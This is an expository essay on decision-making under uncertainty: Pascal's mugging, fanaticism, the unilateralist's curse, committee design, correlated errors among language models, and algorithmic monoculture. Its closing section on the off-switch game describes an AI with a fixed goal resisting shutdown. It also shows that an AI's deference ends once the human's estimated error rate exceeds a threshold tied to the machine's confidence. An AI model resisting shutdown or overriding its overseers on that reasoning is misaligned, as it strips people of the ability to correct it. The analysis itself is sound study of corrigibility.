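Let $m = 2p - 1$ be the gambler's true edge, his average gain per unit staked. For small stakes, growth is roughly $fm - f^2/2$. The first term is the gain from the edge, which rises in proportion to the stake. The second is the damage from swings in wealth, which rises with the square of the stake. Growth therefore peaks at $f = m$ and is back to zero at $f = 2m$. Since the gambler stakes whatever he thinks his edge is, he gets no growth if he overestimates it twofold, and he loses money if he overestimates it by more. If he underestimates it by half, he loses only a quarter of his growth, which is why many gamblers and investors stake less than Kelly's formula gives. They have another reason to do so if they pick the best-looking bet from a long list, because the optimiser's curse will tend to inflate their estimate of its edge.

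### A choice that depends on the tail

The probability of a very rare outcome is hard to check against past results. Suppose an authority can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one in 10 billion chance of saving $10^{15}$ lives. The gamble saves 100,000 lives on average, so an expected-value maximiser takes it. If the authority's probability is a thousand times too high, the gamble saves only 100 lives on average, and the authority has given up the chance to save 1,000 for certain.

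Experience would hardly ever reveal an error like that. The authority would have to watch about 30 billion attempts fail before it could rule out the higher probability with 95 per cent confidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more generally that evidence usually isn't precise enough to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome.

The authority still takes the gamble even if it is 99 per cent sure that its figure is a thousand times too high, because the gamble then saves 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 1,099 lives on average. (Similarly, most of the average in the simulation of ranked threats came from the small chance that a threat was real.) The decision depends on whether the authority gives the higher figure a credence of 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and it has almost no evidence for either.

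### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this problem, which Yudkowsky had named two years earlier, into a short story. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks he may have a one in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times, so he refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at $10^{-16}$. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. He hands them over when the mugger offers $10^{18}$ happy days, because the expected value of that offer is 100 happy days.

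The story involves no infinite values, so Pascal can't escape by rejecting them, as he could with his own wager on the existence of God. If he makes a mistake, it may be giving a single probability to "any promise". Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Pascal's first refusal relied on the chance of payment falling as the promised sum rises, and that the mugger didn't challenge this. If the chance always falls faster than the promise grows, no promise is worth the wallet. But it's hard to see why it should, since someone who really could grant $10^{16}$ days by magic might find $10^{18}$ no harder.

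In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. A tiny error in his probability is enough to make a seemingly good exchange a loss. If the probability should have been $10^{-19}$ rather than $10^{-16}$, the promise was worth only a tenth of a day and Pascal lost by the exchange. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by examining how confident they feel.

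### Should tiny probabilities dominate?

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that Pascal's reasoning is less absurd than it looks. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, however tiny a probability and however large a guaranteed finite value, that probability of some larger finite value is better. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. In his main example, a donor can either spend 2,000 dollars on bednets that will certainly save one life or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the far future. He thinks that funding the research is better, and that even people who reject expected value should accept this.

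The simplest argument is in Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for $10^{50{,}000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and the person dies that night.

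There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept the last ticket as the best, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). The second is to refuse one of the exchanges, however large the prize, which they call timidity. The third is to deny that A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to accept.

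Most people feel sure that the last ticket is worse than the first, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* calls such cases an apparent counterexample to expected value. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss, and in which jurors convicted equally often whether fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 or one in a million. These results show that people neglect risks they shouldn't, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of one in $10^{21}$, where the same neglect might be right.

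Wilkinson also concedes that an opponent could refuse one of the exchanges and consider that a minor drawback. How minor it is depends on the rule the opponent uses to decide which exchange to refuse.

### A prior against extraordinary claims

Karnofsky thought the mugger's victims went wrong before they started multiplying. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he applied shrinkage to the mugging. Suppose the values of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth $X$. If the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of $X$, the posterior mean is

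$$\frac{X}{X^2 + 1}$$

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger's offer is worth less as he promises more. A fixed discount doesn't have this effect. Someone who thinks there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless still values it at $0.0001X$, and the mugger can raise $X$ until the offer seems worth accepting.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he agreed about shrinkage, but that the right prior for the mugger's case is neither normal nor log-normal. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument didn't need a normal or log-normal prior. Who is right depends on how heavy the prior's tail is. If the prior is the heavy-tailed distribution with variance 1 used earlier as an example of a proxy's error, a pure guess of 1,000 is still worth about 0.001, as Karnofsky said. If values instead start at 1 and the chance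 of exceeding $v$ is $1/\sqrt{v}$, the tail is much heavier. A guess of 1,000 is then worth about 64 and a guess of a million about 2,100, so the mugger can again get the wallet by promising more.

Karnofsky's remedy, like Baumann's reply, therefore works only if the chance of a value as large as the one promised falls faster than the promised value grows. Nobody has data on such promises with which to check this.

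A thin-tailed prior can also cause errors when the evidence is good. Suppose careful measurement gives a value of 1,000 with a standard error of 100. The normal prior shrinks this to 0.1, while the heavy-tailed prior with the same variance leaves it at about 960. Some actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have been worth vastly more than typical ones, and an optimiser with a normal prior could reject such an action despite solid evidence of its value.

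### A limit on value

An optimiser can also resist the mugger if its value function has an upper limit. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough, because a function such as Kelly's logarithm rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough promised payoff still makes up for any tiny probability.

Suppose the authority counts lives in full up to $10^{12}$ and none beyond that. The one-in-10-billion gamble is then worth at most 100 lives, and the authority saves the 1,000. With a limit of $10^{14}$, the gamble is worth 10,000 lives and the authority takes it. The limit protects the authority against a wrong probability only by making the choice depend on where the limit is set, which is just as hard to justify as the probability.

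Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger problem with putting an upper limit on value. A lottery has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version raises the prize to 10,000 people, but one win in every hundred now fails and saves only 999. That is plainly a better lottery. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. After 1,000 such changes, the lottery has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people, and saves nobody if it fails. If the limit on value is low enough, this lottery is no better than the original, so at least one of the changes was not an improvement. Yet each change made the prize ten times larger, and its only drawback was a one in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer person.

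If total value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people today also depends on events no one can influence. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the total may already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

Catastrophes raise the question of whether value also has a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of suffering ever stop making things worse. If an optimiser's value function has a lower limit and the world is already close to it, the optimiser will accept a great deal more suffering for a trivial gain elsewhere.

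### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes a more direct remedy, which Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested in 1714. The decision-maker should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, Pascal would disregard the mugger's promise and keep his wallet.

The rule of ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold needs repair. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge $N$. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result has a probability below the threshold, so the rule would have the player ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas offer a version that, except to break ties, ignores only extreme payoffs, where the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that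 badly, is below the threshold. This handles Pruss's game, but Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, leads either to verdicts like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

Even a consistent version would make an optimiser careless about small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that it becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equally small risk of a far worse one. An authority that ignores any risk below one in a million would spend nothing to reduce a dam's risk of collapse from one in two million to one in two billion, and would treat the dam the same whether a town or a city lay below it.

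Small risks also add up. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash as about one in 100, although the risk on any one drive is tiny. A driver who ignores a one-in-two-million risk of death on each of 20,000 journeys has ignored a total risk of about 1 per cent. The essay suggests that she treat wearing a seatbelt as a general commitment. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide which acts to group together, and the grouping can determine whether a risk counts at all.

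Supporters have tried to justify a probability threshold by the limits of human precision. Nicholas Smith argued that no one can calculate probabilities exactly, so a usable theory must let people treat anything within some margin $\varepsilon$ of zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would have to apply to the margin itself, so people could ignore $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually every probability. Rethink Priorities' argument about coarse evidence is more promising, because it explains why the problem starts at very low probabilities. Still, evidence too coarse to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-13}$ is no reason to choose zero either, and rounding down is the more dangerous error when the outcome is a catastrophe.

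### When the first mistake is final

Some defenders of expected value still rely on long-run arguments. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of decisions, and that they should make each decision with the whole series in mind.

The series has to be extremely long before results average out when probabilities are very small. An authority that repeatedly takes the one in 10 billion gamble needs about 7 billion attempts for an even chance of one success. By then it has given up 7 trillion lives that it could have saved for certain. Monton objects that people live only once and don't have time for results to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this is a good reason to avoid such gambles with one's own life, but thinks it matters less in ethics because how well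 the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people.

That reply doesn't help a single optimiser whose choice decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with one unit and make ten independent double-or-nothing bets, staking everything each time with a 0.6 chance of winning. About six will finish with 1,024 units each, and the chance that all of them go broke is only 0.2 per cent. If one gambler holds all 1,000 units and bets the same way, expected wealth is the same, but the chance of losing everything is 99.4 per cent.

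A mistaken optimiser also needs to survive long enough to discover its mistake. Telling a win rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5 fairly reliably takes around 200 bets. If the true rate is 0.5, a gambler who stakes everything each time is ruined after two bets on average. One who stakes 5 per cent of his wealth each time typically still has 78 per cent of it after 200 bets, and can then stop. Waiting for evidence is valuable for the same reason, but only while the choice is still open.

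The risk of an irreversible disaster grows with each project that could cause one. If an authority believes that each of its projects has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster from which nobody recovers, it expects about a 10 per cent chance of disaster over 1,000 projects. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent. Successful projects cannot make up for such a disaster, whereas errors in cost forecasts can cancel out when savings on one bridge cover an overrun on another.

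## Is one decision-maker safer than many?

The risk of a disaster that can't be undone depends on how many people are able to cause it. A thousand independent gamblers are very unlikely to all go broke, but a thousand laboratories that could each let a dangerous virus escape are a much bigger risk than one, because a single mistake can affect everyone. This is the main argument for leaving a decision to one body, and it applies even if everyone is competent and means well.

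### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (working paper 2013, journal version 2016) that when any one of several agents can take an action alone, harmful actions tend to happen too often, even if every agent wants what is best for all. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

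In their model, an action has the same true value $V$ whoever takes it. Each of $N$ agents estimates $V$ with an independent error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors and $V$ is negative, the chance that at least one agent acts is

$$1 - F(-V)^N$$

Suppose the action is truly worth −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, at least one acts wrongly 58 per cent of the time, and with twenty, 97 per cent. This happens even though none of them is biased, because the agent with the highest estimate determines the outcome, as in an auction.

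The same arithmetic applies when any agent can block something good. If a treaty is truly worth +1 and needs all five agents to sign, it fails 58 per cent of the time.

The obvious remedy is to let one agent decide. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest agent may act, which brings the risk back down to 16 per cent. They point out that this rule doesn't protect against the tallest agent's own errors and biases. A majority vote among the five reduces the risk to 3 per cent, and acting on the average of their estimates reduces it to 1.3 per cent. So most of the benefit comes from making a single decision for the group, and the rest comes from using all five estimates.

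Agents who can't communicate can still protect themselves. An agent's choice matters only if everyone else has declined, and those refusals are evidence that the action is bad. Each agent should therefore assume that the others have declined, and act only if its own estimate is well above zero. If true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, Bostrom and colleagues put the best threshold at 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. With four agents and an action worth −1, raising the threshold from zero to about 1 cuts the chance that someone acts from 50 to 9 per cent. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

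### Selection over options

Putting one optimiser in charge does not remove the bias that comes from picking the option with the highest estimate. Suppose it compares five schemes, each truly worth −1, with doing nothing, which is worth 0. The errors in its estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and it takes the estimates at face value. The chance that at least one scheme looks better than doing nothing is $1 - 0.841^5$, or 58 per cent, the same as if five decision-makers had each judged one scheme independently. When that happens, the optimiser picks the scheme with the highest estimate and loses 1.

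The two calculations give the same answer because each depends on the highest of five independent errors. In the first, five agents judge one option, and in the second, one agent judges five options. Both kinds of selection can happen together.

| Who decides | Chance of a harmful action, one option | Chance of a harmful action, five options |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 58% |
| Any of five agents | 58% | 99% |
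| A majority of five, voting on each option | 3% | 15% |
| Five agents who average their estimates | 1.3% | 6% |

Centralising the decision helps a great deal if the list of options stays the same, but it may not help if the central body searches more widely than the agents did. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates. Suppose an international body takes over the decision and compares twenty different schemes. If every scheme is truly worth −1 and the errors in its estimates are independent, the body has a 97 per cent chance of adopting a harmful one, the same as when twenty nations each judged one scheme.

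These figures assume that every option is bad. If the list included some good schemes, a longer search would often find one. They also assume that the errors are independent. The risk falls to 16 per cent if one analyst makes the same mistake about all five schemes, and to 41 per cent if half of the error variance is shared across the schemes.

The optimiser could also shrink its estimates towards the prior mean. This won't change its decision if the prior mean is zero, because a positive estimate stays positive. If it knows that schemes of this kind are worth −1 on average, with a variance of 1, it will act only on an estimate above 1, and the risk with five options falls from 58 to 11 per cent. The agents in the unilateralist's curse need a further correction, because each must also allow for the estimates it can't see.

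### When two approvals are better than one

Stopping harmful actions usually means also stopping some good ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project, while in a polyarchy, either can approve it alone. A market with two banks is roughly a polyarchy, since a borrower turned down by one can try the other.

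Suppose each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. A hierarchy accepts $0.8^2$, or 64 per cent, of the good projects and $0.3^2$, or 9 per cent, of the bad ones. A polyarchy accepts 96 per cent of the good projects and 51 per cent of the bad ones. In the table, half the projects are good, each good one gains 1 unit, and each bad one loses 1.

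| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Gain per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 27.5 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 22.5 |
| Either of two hierarchies of two | 87% | 17% | 35 |
| Majority of five | 94% | 16% | 39 |

To see which arrangement of two is better, we only need to look at projects on which the reviewers disagree, because both arrangements treat all the others alike. Here the reviewers split on 32 per cent of good projects and 42 per cent of bad ones. A project with a split decision is therefore more likely to be bad, and the hierarchy, which rejects it, does better. In general, the polyarchy wins if

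$$\alpha\, x_1\, p_1(1-p_1) \;>\; (1-\alpha)\, x_2\, p_2(1-p_2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of projects that are good, $x_1$ is the gain from a good one, $x_2$ is the loss from a bad one, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a reviewer's chances of accepting each. With these reviewers, the total gain on offer from good projects has to be more than 1.31 times the total loss threatened by bad ones.

Stricter reviewers change the result. If each accepts 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, the polyarchy gains 32.5 units per 100 projects and the hierarchy only 17.5. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible when they presented an earlier, fuller version of the model in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984). Their judgement concerns ordinary investments, where good and bad projects have similar stakes.

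If a bad project does 100 units of harm and a good one still gains 1, the hierarchy of two original reviewers loses 418 units per 100 projects and the polyarchy loses about 2,500. Requiring unanimous approval makes the programme worthwhile only with at least five reviewers, and five would turn down two-thirds of the good projects. A single optimiser with one estimate would do worse than those five, so the argument for central control over dangerous actions actually supports requiring many approvals.

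Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals a committee should require. A simple majority is best if a random project would break even on average and members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. The committee should require more approvals if bad projects are more common or more costly. The model assumes that members report only yes or no, since they can't pass on everything they know.

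### Why numbers help, and when they stop helping

The majority of five did best in the table because of an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, now called the jury theorem. If each of $n$ voters independently has a chance $p$ of being right on a yes-or-no question, and $n$ is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

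Suppose each member of a group is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. With $p = 0.4$, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

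The reliability of a large majority depends mostly on whether voters make their errors independently. Suppose each voter is right 80 per cent of the time overall, with an 85 per cent chance of being right on nine questions in ten and only a 35 per cent chance on the tenth, which is misleading. A very large majority will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 90 per cent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances have pushed each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, the majority of a large enough group is still almost always right, although the group may have to be much larger than if errors were independent.

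Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If every pair of errors has correlation $\gamma$, then $n$ estimates are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, which is never more than $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand advisers are worth about ten.

Shared errors have the opposite effect when anyone can act alone. The table gives the chance that the action truly worth −1 goes ahead.

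| Who decides | Errors independent | Half of error variance shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five agents | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Five agents who average their estimates | 1.3% | 10% | 16% |

When five agents all make the same errors, they are effectively one agent, and it no longer matters how they decide.

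### How far language models share their errors

Language models are unusually good for measuring shared errors, because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to all of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

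That last finding would be worrying if better models share blind spots. But a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so we should expect models to agree more often than if they chose wrong answers at random.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put the question in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Among openly available models from different families, the scores underlying the votes had a correlation of about 0.6. By their formula, if each model is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among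 infinitely many models with that correlation would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one model. Asking the same model several times was almost useless because its answers typically had a correlation close to 1.

Li and Hai also tested how many approvals a committee should require. Choosing the number based on how much loss each kind of error causes, and treating errors as independent, reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlation between errors added 3 percentage points to that reduction. So for a committee of a given size, the approval rule mattered more than modelling the shared errors accurately.

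Other measurements point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Averaging three such forecasts is worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research, and GPT-4o, one of the three models, is now old.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives its main result in its title. It compared a panel of models with a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently.
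- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

The Colombian result is weaker evidence against voting than it looks. An ordinary majority vote counts weak and strong models equally, and someone without the correct answers may not know which model is best. Voting can also help when models share only some of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gave different inputs to three classifiers built on the same underlying model, and their majority vote was more accurate, at 87.7 per cent, than any of the three alone.

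### Many actors who share one algorithm

Firms that make their own decisions but all buy the same software rely on a single estimate, so they could all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even in normal conditions, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

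In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that both firms share. In a simple example, there are three candidates and only one is any good.

| Where the ranking puts the good candidate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 53% | 28% | 19% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, and one of them gets the good candidate 81 per cent of the time. If each uses its own recruiter, the first firm hires the good candidate half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently ranks the remaining candidates, with one weak candidate already gone, and finds the good one 65 per cent of the time. One of the two firms therefore gets the good candidate 82.5 per cent of the time, even though their recruiters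 are worse than the algorithm.

Each firm still does better by using the algorithm. If its rival uses it, the firm's own chance of getting the good candidate is 40.5 per cent with the algorithm and 40.3 per cent without. If its rival uses a recruiter, the figures are 43 and 41 per cent. So both firms adopt the algorithm, and together they choose worse than they would with recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions. A much more accurate algorithm would still be an improvement.

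The loss in the example is small. For a more general version of the model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm picks the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of rankings would give. This requires every ranking to be more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If rankings are badly biased, the loss has no limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover firms that share a misspecified value function.

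Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics of algorithmic monoculture exaggerate. They point out that people's errors aren't independent either, since hiring managers generally overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. They also describe Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's result that if many firms score candidates independently and their errors are light-tailed, the market as a whole hires the best people. If the errors are heavy-tailed, adding firms makes the outcome closer to random, because almost anyone can get one extremely high score.

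### Dissenters and local knowledge

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the curse. They admit that this principle looks bad in hindsight, since it seems to imply, for instance, that Galileo should have stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds more people who did good by acting against those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

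One reply is that we mostly remember the unilateral actions that succeeded. Another is that fear, habit and punishment have usually held dissenters back too much, so a tendency to act alone may have partly corrected for this. Both are plausible, but nobody has a list of all the unilateral actions in history to test them against. The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so it doesn't fit some of the examples, such as Tubman's, where she and the slaveholders who opposed her had different goals.

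Who gets a vote also matters. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Many members of the public would have voted in favour, but they had no access to the papers and couldn't have leaked them. A rule that agents should defer to others who could take the same action can therefore protect a group whose interests differ from everyone else's.

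Dissenters are also useful because they try policies that others reject. Suppose a new policy has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 5 units a year nationwide and an 80 per cent chance of losing 2. Its expected value is −0.6, so an optimiser that can only adopt it everywhere or nowhere will reject it. If one overoptimistic region out of ten tries it for a year, the expected loss is only 0.06 units, and the other regions can copy the policy if it works. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes this point about entrepreneurs, who mostly fail but whose attempts benefit everyone else.

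The trial is a good idea because a failure would stay in one region and end after a year. But Austin's rabbits were also released locally, and they spread across Australia. Armstrong argues that laws, markets and international negotiations already manage the curse in most areas, but that it remains dangerous where they are weak, which he says is the case for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His examples include leaded petrol and experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous.

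A central decision-maker also knows less about each place than local decision-makers do. Suppose each town could build a flood wall that affects only that town, and the value of a wall varies across towns with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An authority that must build everywhere or nowhere gains nothing on average. If each town decides for itself, using an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1, the average gain is 0.28 units per town. If the authority decides town by town from second-hand reports, and the standard deviation of the error is 2, the gain is 0.18. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, stresses that people communicate imperfectly and that coordination takes time, so these losses don't disappear when a government hires more planners.

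Sah also argues that central rule is more volatile, even if it is just as good on average. He compares rulers to investment managers. If each manager's return has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a country that entrusts all its wealth to one manager faces the same 20 per cent. If it divides the wealth equally among 100 managers whose returns are independent, the standard deviation falls to 2 per cent. A country under central rule may get someone like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or someone like Uganda's Idi Amin, and one very bad ruler can do damage that lasts for decades. Sah notes that most developing countries had highly centralised governments after the Second World War and only a handful did well. That fits his argument, but poverty and war may have caused both the dictatorships and the poor results.

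### Races and conflict

A group of decision-makers can do badly even if none of them makes an error. Suppose two companies are developing the same product. The first to launch earns 10 units, and if they launch together they earn 5 each. Testing takes a year, and an untested product has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs each company 30 units.

If both companies test, each earns 5. If only one skips the tests, it expects 10 − 3 = 7 and its rival expects −3. If both skip them, the chance of an accident is 19 per cent and each expects −0.7. Each company is better off skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and expect a loss. A single owner of the two companies would test both products and earn 10 in total.

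Better estimates wouldn't help, because both companies already know all the figures. They need a way to bind each other. Common ownership would do it, but so would a law requiring testing, which would leave them free to make different products in different ways. Agents who disagree can also waste resources by undoing each other's work. Bostrom and colleagues mention this as a cost of the unilateralist's curse even when an action is reversible.

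### Can one optimiser imitate many?

A defender of central control can reply that a single optimiser can do anything a group can. It can commission five estimates and average them, run a pilot in one region, or let towns build their own flood walls. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument that one algorithm could combine the scores of many separate ones to reproduce their decisions exactly, and could often do better by combining the scores more efficiently, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

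Sah and Stiglitz considered the same argument, that a hierarchy can always decentralise itself, and called it misleading at best. If a central body has the right to intervene, it also has a duty to do so when things seem to be going wrong, and it has to collect information to judge when that is. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make it equivalent to a group of independent decision-makers.

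Independent advice is also hard to preserve when one person appoints all the advisers, since a chief who misjudges dams may pick engineers who misjudge them in the same way. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that people form their own views but combine them before doing anything important. This suits actions that would affect everyone. In smaller experiments, a central authority must sometimes let a region continue a scheme that the authority believes is a mistake, or it will learn less than it would from ten independent regions.

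## Does uncertainty about its own objective make an optimiser defer?

An optimiser that trusts its own estimates has little reason to let anyone overrule it. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed building one that aims to maximise what people truly value, but starts out unsure what that is and treats their behaviour as evidence. If someone reaches for the off switch, that suggests the current plan is bad, so the optimiser has a reason to let them press it.

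By contrast, an optimiser with a fixed value function has an incentive to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that the optimiser can't pursue its goal once it is off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the proposal as a game between a machine and a person. The machine is considering an act that has value $U$ for the person. She knows $U$, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

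- It can act at once, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then either allows the act, which yields $U$, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person never makes a mistake. She allows the act if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, neither acting nor switching off can yield more than that. The same must hold on average:

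$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. Waiting lets it avoid the bad cases if it would otherwise have acted, and gain from the good cases if it would otherwise have switched itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the reasoning behind Good's theorem about free evidence, with the person's decision as the evidence.

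The argument works only if her decision depends on $U$. Suppose the act has an expected value of 0.4 and there is a 40 per cent chance that lightning will shut down the machine while it waits. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the machine should act at once. The same reasoning applies if a person presses the switch at random.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the act is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Deferring to someone who is always right is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because she stops the act whenever it is bad.

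Now suppose she misjudges the act with probability $e$, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 2\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 2\,e \;=\; 1.2 - 2e$$

which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate.

| Machine's probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deference ends |
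|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1% |

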